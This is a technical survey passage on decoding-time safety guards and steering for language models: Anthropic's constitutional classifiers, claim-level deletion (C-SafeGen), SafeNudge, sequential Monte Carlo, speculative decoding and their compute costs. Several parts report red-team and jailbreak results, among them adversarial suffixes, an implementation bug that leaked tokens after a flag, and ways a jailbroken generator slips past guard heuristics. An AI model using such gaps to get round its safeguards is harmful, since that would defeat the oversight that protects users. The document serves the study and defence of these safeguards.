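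An operator can choose the buffer separately from the size of the unit, for example by holding back a few tokens while a token-level guard checks them. *Withholding the Completing Chunk* (August 2026) develops a strict version of this for rules that a program can check in the text itself. It shows that the streamed check gives the same result as the specified check on buffered text. This guarantee covers only a narrow set of declared rules, and the method can't recognize a paraphrase or consider context as a learned guard can.

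### Guards on a commercial service

Anthropic has published measurements from the traffic of its chatbot, Claude. The company's classifiers cover a narrow range of dangers, mainly help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The developers write a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the classifiers should block and allow. For example, the classifiers should allow explanations of the properties of household chemicals but block explanations of how to purify restricted ones. Language models generate training examples from this list, so the developers can change the rules by editing the list and retraining the classifiers.

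The 2025 system has two classifiers. One checks the prompt, and the other scores the answer at every token and stops the stream when a score crosses the threshold. Sharma and colleagues tested a version made from Claude 3.5 Haiku with rules about chemical weapons. In an automated test, the model refused more than 95% of jailbreak attempts with the classifiers and 14% without them. On Claude.ai, the share of refused requests rose by 0.38 percentage points. The classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

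When the output classifier fires, the user doesn't get the rest of the answer. The surrounding software has to stop the output quickly for this to work. In an early test, an implementation error let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged harmful content.

A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the prompt. It checks the prompt first and then the answer in batches of tokens as the model writes. Testers found 2 serious weaknesses in 226,000 attempts, about half the rate of the older design, which had 13 in 695,000, though two cases are too few to be sure of the difference. The exchange classifier used about 50% more computation than the older pair.

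To reduce computation, the developers put a smaller classifier in front. It reads everything and passes about 10% of the traffic to a classifier three times its size, which makes the final decision. A false alarm by the small classifier therefore uses some extra computation but doesn't by itself lead to a refusal. Together with newer models and other optimizations, this reduced computation by a factor of 5.4 compared with the exchange classifier alone.

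In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe on the generator's activations. The second stage combines a probe with a separate classifier. To keep one odd token from triggering the probe, the training averages its raw scores $z$ over the last $M$ tokens:

$$\bar{z}_t = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=0}^{M-1} z_{t-k}$$

This serves much the same purpose as Qwen's two-token rule. The loss also gives more weight to the tokens that matter most for the verdict, so the probe can rate a prefix as harmless even if the answer later becomes harmful. Anthropic's earlier training method would have penalized that rating.

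The final system uses less than a fortieth of the compute of the original exchange classifier. If the older pair of classifiers added the 23.7% to inference compute that Sharma and colleagues measured, the new system would add roughly 1%. It flagged 0.05% of exchanges in production traffic. Cunningham and colleagues call this a refusal rate, but they measured it in a shadow deployment, in which the classifiers run on real traffic without affecting the answers.

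Both Anthropic systems stop answers and leave the token probabilities unchanged. When the first stage of the newer system flags an exchange, it sends the exchange to a stronger classifier, not to a different generator. The published results for FUDGE, DExperts, controlled decoding and value-filtered decoding come from experiments on test prompts rather than production use. A developer could be steering tokens in a commercial service without publishing it, but Anthropic's production figures are evidence only for stopping answers.

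## Going back, or keeping several drafts

A guard that stops an answer leaves the user with a fragment. If the program instead deletes the flagged part and lets the generator try again, the user may still get a complete answer. The program can also write several drafts in parallel and drop the ones that go wrong.

### Deleting one claim at a time

C-SafeGen, the method by Kang and colleagues, detects where each claim ends by checking the generator's probabilities for closing tokens, such as a period or a line break. It treats a claim as complete when one of these probabilities rises above a set level and the claim has reached a minimum length.

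The guard then scores the text so far. It gives one probability to "safe" and others to categories of harm such as violence, and the program deletes the claim if

$$G(\text{safe}) - \max_{c}\, G(c) \le \alpha_b$$

where $c$ runs over the categories of harm. With $\alpha_b = 0.5$, a claim that the guard rates 0.7 safe and 0.3 violent has a margin of 0.4, so the generator has to start again from the end of the previous claim. A higher threshold deletes more. (Kang and colleagues describe $\alpha_b = 1$ as strict enforcement, but the margin can't exceed 1, so their formula would delete every claim and the program would never finish.)

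Under a jailbreak, the generator may write one flagged claim after another. Once the program has deleted more than a set number of tokens, it perturbs the generator by adding noise to its key-value cache, or by masking or shuffling parts of the cache, so that the next attempts vary more. The published algorithm never lowers the count of deleted tokens, so the perturbed generator writes the rest of the answer. This step requires access to the generator's internals, so only the part of the framework that measures risk can work with closed models, though Kang and colleagues present the framework as suitable for them.

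C-SafeGen took just under 5 seconds per prompt when the guard also had a cache, and about 7 without one. Generating ten complete answers and keeping the safest took over 40 seconds, and the average risk was higher. If the ten answers were generated one after another, each took about 4 seconds, so C-SafeGen's checking and redrawing added little to the time for a single answer. Generating the ten in parallel would shorten the wait but not reduce the computation.

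### Why redrawing the last claim distorts the text

Kang and colleagues also claim, in their third theorem, that C-SafeGen without the perturbation step samples exactly from the generator's distribution restricted to safe texts. Masking fails to sample from the equivalent distribution when a grammar, rather than a guard, determines which texts are allowed. The theorem assumes that one unsafe claim makes the whole text unsafe and that at least one safe text exists.

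Suppose an answer has two claims. The generator starts with claim A or claim B with equal odds, and both are safe. The second claim is safe with probability 0.9 after A and 0.1 after B. Safe answers that start with A then have a total probability of 0.45, and those that start with B have 0.05, so the distribution restricted to safe answers starts with A 90% of the time. C-SafeGen keeps the first claim because the guard has approved it, and redraws only the second until it passes, so its answers still start with A 50% of the time.

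The theorem is therefore false as stated, and the mistake is in how the proof counts the redraws. Let $u$ be the probability that the next claim is unsafe and $v$ the probability of one particular safe claim. The program can accept that claim on the first attempt, after one rejection, after two, and so on, with total probability

$$v + uv + u^2v + \dots = \frac{v}{1-u}$$

The proof multiplies every term by an extra $1-u$, which reduces the total to $v$, and then divides the probability of every finished text by the same constant. The program instead divides by $1-u$ at every claim. In the example, $1-u$ for the second claim is 0.9 after A and 0.1 after B. C-SafeGen therefore renormalizes locally, as a mask does, but over claims instead of tokens.

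The theorem would hold if every claim had the same chance of being safe whatever came before it. At the other extreme, suppose no safe claim can follow B. The theorem's conditions are still met because safe texts exist, but half the time the program would start with B and redraw the second claim forever.

The distortion can also make the output less safe when the guard makes mistakes. Suppose the guard approves every safe claim but misses 5% of unsafe ones. After B, nine out of ten attempts are unsafe, and the program keeps trying until the guard approves one. About 31% of the accepted second claims after B would be unsafe, compared with 0.6% after A. Since C-SafeGen starts with B half the time, about 16% of its answers would contain an unsafe claim. If the program instead restarted from the beginning after each rejection, about 5% would.

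Restarting gives exactly the right distribution, and in this example it is also faster, generating an average of 4 claims per answer compared with about 6.6 for redrawing. But the number of claims it generates grows quickly with the length of the answer. For an answer of ten claims, each safe with probability 0.9, restarting at every flagged claim takes about 19 claims on average, while redrawing takes about 11. A guard that predicted how the text would continue could avoid the restarts. If the program kept the first claim with probability 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B, that claim would have the right odds before the second was written.

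### What the risk certificate covers

C-SafeGen also provides a certificate, an upper bound on risk that holds with a chosen probability. To compute it, the operator runs the system on calibration prompts, averages the guard's risk scores for the answers, and adds a margin for sampling error. With 500 prompts, an average score of 0.05 and 95% confidence, the bound would be just under 0.08. The operator can also test several deletion thresholds this way and keep those whose risk is below a target.

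The proof and the experiments concern average risk, although the theorem is worded as if it limited the risk of a single answer. The average can be low even if a few answers are very dangerous. The bound also applies only to risk as the guard scores it. In the experiments, the same model selects which claims to delete and supplies the risk scores, so a harmful claim that it misses is neither deleted nor counted as risk. The calibration prompts also have to resemble the prompts that users will send. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the certificate depends on the quality of the guard and that new kinds of attack could invalidate it.

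They tested C-SafeGen on harmful requests from two benchmarks, AdvBench and JailbreakBench, with suffixes optimized to break each generator's safety training. C-SafeGen had the lowest risk of the six methods, which included SafeDecoding and best-of-ten, and the measured risks stayed within the certified bounds. The paper reports these results for "Llama-3.1-8B" and "Llama-3.1-13B". Meta released Llama 3.1 with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, so it is unclear which model the second name means. The experiments measured risk and running time but not whether the answers were still useful.

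### Other ways of going back

CARDS, from *Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024), also redraws rejected text, but it uses an ordinary reward model in place of a guard. *RAIN* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2023) has the generator evaluate its own text and search through alternatives before committing to one. SafeNudge, from *Safeguarding Large Language Models in Real-time with Tunable Safety-Performance Trade-offs* (Fonseca, Bell and Stoyanovich, 2025), leaves nearly all the text in place and adds a note that only the generator receives.

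| Method | What it goes back over | Judge | Response to a bad score |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-SafeGen | One claim | Guard model | Deletes the claim and redraws it |
| CARDS | One segment, up to about 32 tokens | Reward model | Deletes the segment and redraws it |
| RAIN | A short span and its trial continuations | The generator | Explores other spans first |
| SafeNudge | One token | Probe on the generator | Replaces the token with a hidden note |

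CARDS ends a segment when the generator becomes unsure what comes next, which tends to happen at the start of a new idea. It measures this by the entropy of the next-token distribution, a number that is high when many tokens are about equally likely. The program accepts a segment with probability

$$\min\left\{1,\; \exp\!\left(\frac{r - \tau(t)}{\beta}\right)\right\}$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score for the whole text so far, $\tau(t)$ is a threshold that rises as the text gets longer, and $\beta$ sets how much tolerance there is for scores below it.

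Working in segments saves a lot of computation. For 100 answers from LLaMA-7B, CARDS took 76 minutes, while choosing the best of 20 complete answers took 235 and scoring candidates at every token, as ARGS does, took 239. Safety improved much less. On AdvBench, the share of successful attacks fell from 100% to 93% with LLaMA-7B and from 71% to 63% with Mistral-7B.

CARDS relies on the reward model to score unfinished answers sensibly. Li, Wang and colleagues report that the scores of their segments correlate strongly with those of the finished answers. *TreeBoN* (2024), which presents a competing method, disputes this for answers longer than 128 tokens. In its tests, the score a third of the way through such an answer had little correlation with the final score, even when the text stopped at the end of a complete thought.

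RAIN looks ahead before it decides. The program samples several short spans that could come next, extends the most promising one, and asks the generator whether the result is harmful. It then returns to the starting point and tries again. To choose which span $X$ to explore, it maximizes

$$v(X) + c\,p(X)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_{X'} n(X')}}{1 + n(X)}$$

Here $v$ is the average of the generator's verdicts on texts that begin with the span, $p$ is the span's probability, $n$ counts how often the program has explored it, and the sum runs over all the alternatives. The first term favors spans that have led to good verdicts, and the second favors likely spans that the program has rarely explored. After enough rounds, the program keeps the span it explored most and restarts the search from there.

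On Anthropic's HH-RLHF prompts, RAIN raised the share of LLaMA-30B's answers that GPT-4 rated harmless from 82% to 97%, but took about four times as long as ordinary generation. With LLaMA-7B, the share rose only from 64% to 69%. The smaller model is a poor judge, with only 52% of its verdicts correct, compared with 81% for the 30B model.

When LLaMA-30B wrote 500 complete answers and chose the best, the share of harmless answers rose only to 88%. The paper attributes this to the enormous number of possible texts. But if 82% of single answers are harmless, most sets of 500 must contain a harmless one, so the model probably has more trouble choosing a harmless answer than writing one. RAIN averages many verdicts for each span, so a single wrong verdict matters less.

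SafeNudge acts when a small classifier on the generator's last hidden state detects an unsafe answer. It replaces the latest token with a note, worded as the generator's apology for what it was about to write and a promise of a very safe answer. It then repeats the last few visible tokens after the note, which the user never sees, so that the visible text reads smoothly. SafeNudge does this at most once per answer.

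Fonseca and colleagues tested SafeNudge on AdvBench requests, forcing each answer to begin with a phrase such as "Sure, here is a". The share of unsafe answers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fell from 55.4% to 25.0%, and generation took about a third longer per token. For a version of the model whose safety training other developers had removed, the share fell only from 82.7% to 72.3%, because the note relies on the generator's safety training to work.

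### Several drafts at once

Beam search keeps several drafts in progress, unlike all these methods, which settle on one text as they go. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) describes a version in which the program extends each draft with several candidate chunks and uses a reward model's scores to help choose which ones to pursue. This favors high-scoring texts, but it doesn't preserve the generator's relative probabilities of acceptable texts.

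Sequential Monte Carlo, an older statistical method, keeps drafts at random in proportion to a weight. Lew, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023) proposed it as a general way to steer language models in *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs*. Suppose there are ten drafts of the two-claim answer, five that start with A and five with B. The model samples each draft's second claim freely, and a guard gives safe drafts a weight of 1 and unsafe drafts 0. On average, 4.5 of the A drafts and 0.5 of the B drafts survive, the correct ratio of 90 to 10. The program replaces the discarded drafts with copies of the survivors, and the model continues each copy independently.

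Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*, combine this with a grammar mask. Their program repeats three steps:

1. It extends every unfinished draft by one token, drawn under the mask.
2. It updates each draft's weight:

$$w_t = w_{t-1}\; Z_t\; \frac{\Phi(y_{\le t})}{\Phi(y_{<t})}$$

3. It draws a new set of drafts from the old ones, with chances proportional to their weights, and makes the weights equal again.

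$Z_t$ is again the total probability of the legal tokens. A mask divides by $Z_t$, so multiplying the draft's weight by it undoes the distortion. In the PyTorch example, this would cut the weight of a draft that had reached `matrix_` to 0.41% of its previous value, and the program would almost certainly replace that draft with a copy of a better one. $\Phi$ is the score from checks that are too slow to run on every token in the vocabulary, such as executing the code written so far. It could also come from a second language model that criticizes the draft.

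The third step, resampling, reduces the variety of drafts, so the program does it only when a few drafts hold most of the weight. To check this, it calculates the effective number of drafts, $(\sum w)^2 / \sum w^2$. For example, five drafts with a weight of 0.9 each and five with 0.1 each count as about 6.1 drafts. Loula and colleagues give one third of the actual number of drafts as an example threshold, so with ten drafts the program would resample when the effective number fell below about 3.3.

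In theory, the output approaches the global target as the number of drafts grows. Loula summarized this for MIT's news service as "In the end, you get the right answer" (Zewe, 2025, *Making AI-generated code more accurate in any language*). With only ten drafts, that result is not guaranteed, because if acceptable texts are very rare, all ten may go wrong before the checks can favor a good one.

### The results for code, queries and molecules

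Loula and colleagues tried the method on four tasks, with ten drafts each. In goal inference, the generator reads a description of a plan for stacking blocks and writes the plan's goal in a formal planning language. The check simulates the plan and compares the outcome with the goal written so far. For Python, the check runs the finished lines on a test case and looks for errors. For database queries, it looks up whether each column belongs to the table in question, and for molecules, it uses a program that recognizes invalid structures. The generator was Llama 3 70B for Python and Llama 3.1 8B for the other tasks.

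| Task | Generator alone | Grammar mask | Ten drafts, weighted only at the end | Ten drafts, with resampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal inference, correct | 6.3% | 8.6% | 25.7% | 41.9% |
| Python, correct | 21.3% | not used | 34.6% | 40.7% |
| Database queries, correct | 53.1% | 55.9% | 61.8% | 62.0% |
| Molecules, drug-likeness from 0 to 1 | 0.132 | 0.189 | 0.404 | 0.577 |

The last two columns are the fairest comparison, since both use ten drafts and the same checks. Pruning and copying drafts along the way helped a lot with goals and molecules and somewhat with Python, but made no real difference to database queries. The larger gains over the generator alone come partly from the checks, which supply information that the generator is not given. For example, in the Python task the program can run the code on a test case before choosing an answer.

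Correcting for the mask's distortion mattered less. Adding only this correction to a grammar raised the share of correct database queries from 55.9% to 59.7% but didn't improve goal inference. The researchers suggest the distortion may be milder in tasks like these than in ordinary prose.

Zewe reports that the method let a small open model do better at Python than a commercial model more than twice its size. The small model was Llama with 70 billion parameters, and the commercial one was Codex-002, an older OpenAI model whose score came from an earlier publication.

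The paper describes the overhead as minimal and reports that checks rarely took more than about 30 milliseconds per token. That figure excludes the computation needed to write ten drafts. In all four tasks, programs did the checks rather than a second language model, so the results don't show how the method would perform with a guard that is sometimes wrong. A guard's errors would directly affect the drafts' weights, and the program would make extra copies of any draft the guard overrated.

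### One model writes the rules for others

*Self-Steering Language Models* (Grand, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write the checks and decide when to compare the drafts. In its system, DisCIPL, GPT-4o reads the user's request and writes a short Python program for it. Many copies of a much smaller model, Llama-3.2-1B, then write drafts under that program, using the library that Lew and colleagues built for sequential Monte Carlo. If the program crashes, GPT-4o gets the error message and tries again.

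In one example, a sentence must contain the word "Glasgow" at a fixed position. The program lets the small model choose the other words and inserts "Glasgow" itself. It then multiplies the draft's weight by the probability the small model gave "Glasgow" there. After "The year begins", this probability is tiny, so that draft disappears, while drafts where the word fits naturally survive. The program can also pass notes to the small model, such as how much money is left in a shopping budget.

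Grand and colleagues tested DisCIPL with 32 drafts on writing sentences and paragraphs that met strict requirements, such as an exact number of characters, and on puzzles that included poems and travel plans. Each cell shows the share of answers that met the requirements, then a coherence score out of 10 from GPT-4o-mini.

| System | Sentences | Paragraphs | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B alone | 4% / 9.00 | 60% / 7.78 | 8% / 8.72 |
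| Llama-3.2-1B with DisCIPL | 81% / 5.71 | 88% / 7.45 | 42% / 6.38 |
| GPT-4o alone | 24% / 9.08 | 87% / 9.27 | 25% / 9.40 |
| o1, a reasoning model | 95% / 7.66 | 99% / 8.82 | 82% / 9.00 |

GPT-4o was much better at writing a program to enforce the rules for sentences than at following those rules itself. But the small model's text became noticeably less coherent when the program steered it, and o1 did better on all three sets without steering. Resampling helped coherence. When the program weighted the sentence drafts only at the end, 87% met the requirements, but the coherence score fell to 5.30.

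The programs GPT-4o wrote also tended to compare drafts too often, after every word, even when GPT-4o had seen an example that did otherwise. On a task that required certain words to appear, a draft lost weight as soon as it used one of them, because the small model gave that word a low probability. The program then often discarded the draft. With more than eight drafts, the success rate fell.

In DisCIPL, GPT-4o writes the rules once and never reads the drafts, whereas GPT-4 approved every token in the 2023 experiment. This avoids most of the expense, but it also means GPT-4o can't detect when a draft follows the rules and still says something wrong or harmful. The program could call a language model to judge such cases, although Grand and colleagues leave rules that involve degrees of quality, such as steering by a reward model, to future work.

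## What it costs to run two models together

DisCIPL calls GPT-4o once per request, so the cost of using GPT-4o hardly grows with the length of the answer. A second model that scores tokens runs hundreds of times per answer, and the generator often has to wait for it.

### Operations per token

A transformer with $N$ parameters performs about $2N$ arithmetic operations for each token it processes, one multiplication and one addition per parameter. *Reward-Guided Speculative Decoding for Efficient LLM Reasoning* (Liao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses this approximation to compare methods. The approximation leaves out the computation for attention over earlier text, which grows with the length of that text.

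At two operations per parameter, a generator with 70 billion parameters needs 140 billion operations per token, and a companion with 1 billion needs 2 billion. But a classifier has to process every candidate token separately. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of reward models, gives this as the reason token-level guidance is slow.

| Companion | Billions of operations per token | Added to a 70B generator |
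|---|---|---|
| 1B model, one pass | 2 | 1.4% |
| Two 1B models, one pass each | 4 | 2.9% |
| 8B model, one pass | 16 | 11% |
| 1B model, 50 candidates | 100 | 71% |
| 8B model, 50 candidates | 800 | 571% |

The last two rows don't apply to GeDi, DExperts and GenARM because their companion models are language models, which need only one or two passes to score the whole vocabulary. FUDGE uses a classifier instead, but scores only likely tokens.

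A program can also skip the companion's check when the generator gives one token nearly all the probability. If that probability is 99.9%, a companion using Bayes' rule would have to favor the alternatives by a factor of 999 to reach even odds. However, a jailbroken generator can give a harmful word nearly all the probability, and the companion would then not check it. Skipping also saves less than it seems to, because a transformer companion must still process the skipped tokens before it can score a later one, although it can do so in one pass.

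### Memory and waiting time

Counting operations can be a poor guide to speed. The chips must read all the generator's weights from memory to produce a token, about 140 GB for 70 billion parameters at two bytes each. When a server handles only a few texts at once, reading the weights takes longer than the arithmetic. Chen, Borgeaud and colleagues (2023) point out in *Accelerating Large Language Model Decoding with Speculative Sampling* that a large model can therefore score several tokens in parallel in about the time it takes to generate one. Similarly, a companion that scores 50 candidates together reads its weights only once, so the delay can be much smaller than 71%.

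A small second model can take longer per token than its size suggests. Chen and colleagues ran Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on 16 of Google's TPU chips at 14.1 milliseconds per token. A model with 7 billion parameters, 10% as many, took 5 milliseconds at best, or 35% as long. It reached that speed on four chips and was slower on all 16 because the chips spent more time communicating. The researchers then built a 4-billion-parameter model with only eight wide layers, which needed less communication and took 1.8 milliseconds. If Chinchilla had to wait for the second model at every token, its speed would fall from 71 tokens per second to 52 with the 7-billion-parameter model and 63 with the 4-billion-parameter one.

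A busy server reads the weights once for many conversations at a time. Arithmetic then becomes the bottleneck, so the percentages in the table are closer to the real slowdown.

### Waiting for the companion, or letting it lag

With reweighting or filtering, the program needs the companion's scores before it can choose a token. DExperts' small models need only the prefix, so they can run on other chips while the generator computes its own logits. Each round then takes as long as the slowest model, plus the time to combine the results. A classifier that scores the likely tokens has to wait for the generator to list them, so the two models' running times add up.

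A streaming guard can run alongside the generator, slightly behind it. If the generator writes 50 tokens per second and the guard takes 200 milliseconds to check a token and stop the stream, the user sees about ten more tokens before the stream stops. Holding back the latest ten tokens prevents this and delays the text by 0.2 seconds without slowing it down. If the guard also needs the next 50 tokens as context to detect the harm, the buffer has to hold 60 tokens, which delays the text by 1.2 seconds. SentGuard also delays text to keep harmful output from the user, but it works with whole sentences.

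The guard also has to read as fast as the generator writes. If it reads 40 tokens per second while the generator writes 50, it is 100 tokens behind by the end of a 500-token answer, and a buffer of fixed size no longer helps. Reading several tokens per pass would let it catch up. A lag matters more when the output is a command, such as a request to send an email, because the program can't take back an email. It has to hold the whole command until the guard has finished.

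### Speculative decoding

Speculative decoding takes advantage of the fact that checking several tokens takes a large model about as long as writing one. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2022), in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding*, and Chen and colleagues developed it independently. Each round has four steps:

1. A small draft model writes a few tokens, say four, one after another.
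2. The large model processes all four in a single pass, which gives its own distribution at each position and at the one after.
3. The program goes through the draft from left to right and keeps each token $v$ with probability

$$\min\left\{1,\; \frac{p(v)}{d(v)}\right\}$$

where $p$ is the large model's distribution at that position and $d$ is the draft model's.

4. At the first rejection, the program discards the rest of the draft and draws a replacement with probability proportional to $\max\{0,\, p(v)-d(v)\}$. If all four tokens pass, it draws a fifth from the large model.

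In the refund example, the generator gave "refund", "check" and "replace" probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Suppose the draft model gives them 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. The program always keeps a drafted "refund" or "replace" but keeps "check" only half the time, which lowers the probability of "check" to 0.3. When it rejects "check", it always substitutes "refund", the only token to which the draft model gave a lower probability than the generator did. The probability of "refund" is therefore 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5, the same as the generator's.

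In general, the program drafts and keeps a token $v$ with probability $\min\{d(v), p(v)\}$, and the replacement step adds $\max\{0, p(v)-d(v)\}$. The two always add up to $p(v)$.

With the 4B model as the draft model, Chinchilla wrote code 2.46 times as fast and news summaries 1.92 times as fast. Each round takes at least 21.3 milliseconds, made up of four draft tokens at 1.8 milliseconds each and one Chinchilla pass at 14.1 milliseconds. The measured speeds therefore imply at least 3.7 tokens per round for code and 2.8 for summaries. Code is probably easier to draft because it contains many stock phrases. Leviathan and colleagues report speedups of two to three times with T5-XXL, an older Google model. Each additional draft token helps less than the one before, because a rejection discards everything after it.

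*Decoding Speculative Decoding* (Yan, Agarwal and Venkataraman, 2024) reports more than 350 experiments in which the speedup depended heavily on how long the draft model took to run, but not strongly on how well it modeled language. *Secure Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports speedups of 1.05 to 1.85 times with exact verification. It also found that loosening the acceptance test weakened resistance to attacks faster than it lowered task accuracy.

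Speculative decoding can also speed up a steered generator. The program applies the companion's changes to $p$ before the acceptance test, as Chen and colleagues do with nucleus sampling, so the output follows the steered distribution. A companion like those in DExperts could also process the whole draft in one pass instead of running once per token.

### Scoring the draft

Reward-guided speculative decoding (RSD), the method of Liao and colleagues, does not preserve the exact match with the large model. The draft model writes one reasoning step, ending at a blank line. A process reward model, trained to judge unfinished reasoning, scores the step from 0 to 1. If the score is at least 0.7, the program keeps the step. Otherwise the large model writes a replacement.

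The large model receives a step only after the program has accepted it, and it wrote nothing for 48% of the questions in MATH500. The table shows average accuracy on six benchmarks, mostly in mathematics and science, and on MATH500 alone. RSD used a scorer with 7 billion parameters.

| Large model | Draft model | Method | Six benchmarks | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | none | Large model alone | 65.3% | 83.2% |
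| 7B | 1.5B | Speculative decoding | 64.6% | 83.4% |
| 7B | 1.5B | RSD | 66.1% | 84.6% |
| 72B | none | Large model alone | 71.8% | 85.6% |
| 72B | 7B | Speculative decoding | 71.1% | 84.8% |
| 72B | 7B | RSD | 72.7% | 88.0% |

Ordinary speculative decoding should match the large model exactly, but its average score was 0.7 points lower both times. Liao and colleagues attribute this to rounding errors. RSD's average gains of 0.8 and 0.9 points are hardly larger than that gap, so the saving in computation is the stronger result. On MATH500, the 72B model alone used nearly 4.4 times as many operations as RSD with the 72B model.

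Liao and colleagues call the scorer's overhead minimal because it runs about 18 times per question, which they compare to generating 18 tokens. The comparison is fair for the number of passes, but the scorer also has to read every token of every step. A 7B draft model and a 7B scorer together need 28 billion operations per token, compared with 144 billion for the 72B model, so even if the large model never ran, computation would fall by a factor of at most about 5.1.

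The results were weaker for general conversation. No process reward model was available, so the researchers used a reward model for complete answers, with a 1B draft model and an 8B large model. Against GPT-4 Turbo's answers, RSD won 18.9% of comparisons, the large model alone won 24.5% and the draft model won 7.1%.

Other methods change when the large model runs. *Arbitrage* (2025) points out that RSD's fixed threshold calls the large model even when that model is unlikely to write a better step. Its own method calls the large model only when an improvement is expected. *SPECS* (Cemri, Rajaraman and colleagues, 2025) starts with the large model and switches to drafts once the scores are high. *From Tokens to Steps* (2026) replaces the separate scorer, which adds delay, with signals from inside the models.

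### Guided speculative inference

RSD accepts any step with a high enough score, even if the large model would hardly ever have written it. Geuter, Mroueh and Alvarez-Melis (2025), in *Guided Speculative Inference for Efficient Test-Time Alignment of LLMs*, take the large model's probabilities into account as well. Their target is the large model's distribution tilted towards high rewards, the same form as the RLHF target. They rewrite it in terms of the draft model:

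$$p(y \mid x)\,e^{\beta r(x,y)} = d(y \mid x)\,e^{\beta \tilde r(x,y)}, \qquad \tilde r = r + \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{p(y \mid x)}{d(y \mid x)}$$

Here $y$ is a reasoning step, $r$ is its score, and a larger $\beta$ gives the score more weight. The program can therefore sample from the draft model and correct for the difference.

For each step, the draft model writes $n$ versions, the scorer rates them, and the large model computes their probabilities in one parallel pass. The program picks one version with probability proportional to $e^{\beta \tilde r}$, where $\tilde r$ is the version's adjusted score. If the chosen version's adjusted score is below 0.5, the large model writes $n$ versions of its own, and the program picks one of those by reward.

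The table shows results with $n = 16$. The times per answer multiply the average time per step by the average number of steps.

| Method | Qwen2.5-Math, 1.5B and 7B | Qwen3, 1.7B and 14B | Drafts accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft model, best of 16 per step | 5.4 s | 26 s | not applicable |
| RSD | 6.3 s | 28 s | 97% and 98% |
| Guided speculative inference | 8.2 s | 33 s | 82% and 92% |
| Large model, best of 16 per step | 9.9 s | 45 s | not applicable |

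Guided speculative inference was more accurate than RSD, which accepted almost every draft and so performed much like the draft model. With Qwen3 and $n = 16$, guided speculative inference was about 3% less accurate, in relative terms, than the large model. It reduced the time per answer by at most 28%, measured against a large model that writes several versions of every step, not against ordinary generation. Much of the remaining time goes to the 7B scorer, which is over four times the size of Qwen3's draft model.

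Geuter and colleagues left out ordinary speculative decoding with several versions per step because it scales poorly when generating many texts at once. They cite a test in which EAGLE-2, an advanced form of speculative decoding, produced up to 50% fewer tokens per second than the large model alone.

They also prove that the step they sample has a KL divergence of at most $\epsilon$ from the target if

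$$n \;\ge\; \frac{(\chi^2 + 1)\,e^{2\beta r_{\max}} - 1}{e^{\epsilon} - 1}$$

where $\chi^2$ measures how far apart the two models are and $r_{\max}$ is the highest possible score. The experiments used $\beta = 20$ and scores up to 1, which makes the exponential about $2 \times 10^{17}$. Even with two identical models and $\epsilon = 1$, the theorem would require more than $10^{17}$ drafts per step, and the experiments used at most 256. The output may still be close to the target, but the theorem doesn't show it.

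The correction can also reject good work. In one of the paper's examples, the program rejected a correct step because the large model would have worded it differently.

An operator could replace the scorer with a safety guard, so that risky steps from a small model go to a larger and better-trained one, but none of these experiments tested that. Both methods accept the large model's replacement however low its score, so a supervisor would need a further check.

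### Matching vocabularies

Adding two models' logits makes sense only if each entry stands for the same token in both vocabularies. If entry 5,000 is "refund" in one and "ing" in the other, the sum is meaningless. Speculative decoding's acceptance test has the same requirement, and Chen and colleagues trained their draft model with Chinchilla's tokenizer.

Matching tokens by their spelling solves only part of the problem. Suppose the generator has a single token for "refund", but the companion splits it into "re" and "fund". The companion's probability for "re" also covers "reply" and "replace", so the program would have to run the companion a second time to find the probability of "refund". This limits DExperts and proxy-tuning mostly to models from the same family. A guard or classifier that reads text doesn't have this problem, because the program can split the text again with the companion's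 own tokenizer.

### What commercial interfaces return

Some providers return log probabilities, or logprobs, for the few most likely tokens. The logprobs are enough to reweight those tokens, because at a temperature of 1 the difference between two tokens' logprobs equals the difference between their logits. DExperts used this method to steer GPT-3 Ada.

Newer models often return no logprobs. OpenAI's reference page *Create chat completion* warns that parameter support varies by model, particularly for newer reasoning models. A user in the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* quotes the error message for the GPT-5 series, "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models". According to another thread, *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, no OpenAI reasoning model has offered them since o1-preview.

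Google's guide *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* explains how to get the chosen token and its main alternatives through Vertex AI, its cloud service. LangChain, which makes software for connecting to language models, lists a range of 1 to 20 candidates for Google's setting. But *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, a forum post by J_Kvt, reports that those two models return no log probabilities (logprobs), while the older Gemini 2.5 Flash does. Another post, *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)*, reports that Google's newer interface omits the settings. These are individual users' reports, and providers can change what they return at any time.

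Even when the API returns logprobs, a customer who wants to steer every token has to send a separate request for each one. If each request adds 50 milliseconds of network delay, a 500-token answer takes 25 seconds longer. For most customers of closed models, the practical choices are a guard that reads the text as it streams, a check on the finished answer, or the provider's own structured-output mode.

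### A probe or a separate model

A probe that only monitors the output adds little to the computation or time needed to generate text. A linear probe on a hidden state of 8,192 numbers, a typical size for a 70B model, needs about 16,000 operations per token, while the generator needs more than eight million times as many. Kelp is much larger than a linear probe, but it added only 1.9% to the generation time.

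A probe that filters candidates can require far more computation, because the generator must process each candidate to produce the hidden state that the probe reads. In value-filtered decoding, an accepted candidate wastes no work, since the generator had to process that token next anyway. But each rejected candidate wastes a full pass of the generator, which takes 140 billion operations for a 70B model. A separate 1B companion needs 2 billion operations for each candidate, accepted or not. By this count, the separate model needs less arithmetic if more than about 1.4% of candidates are rejected, though it may be less accurate.

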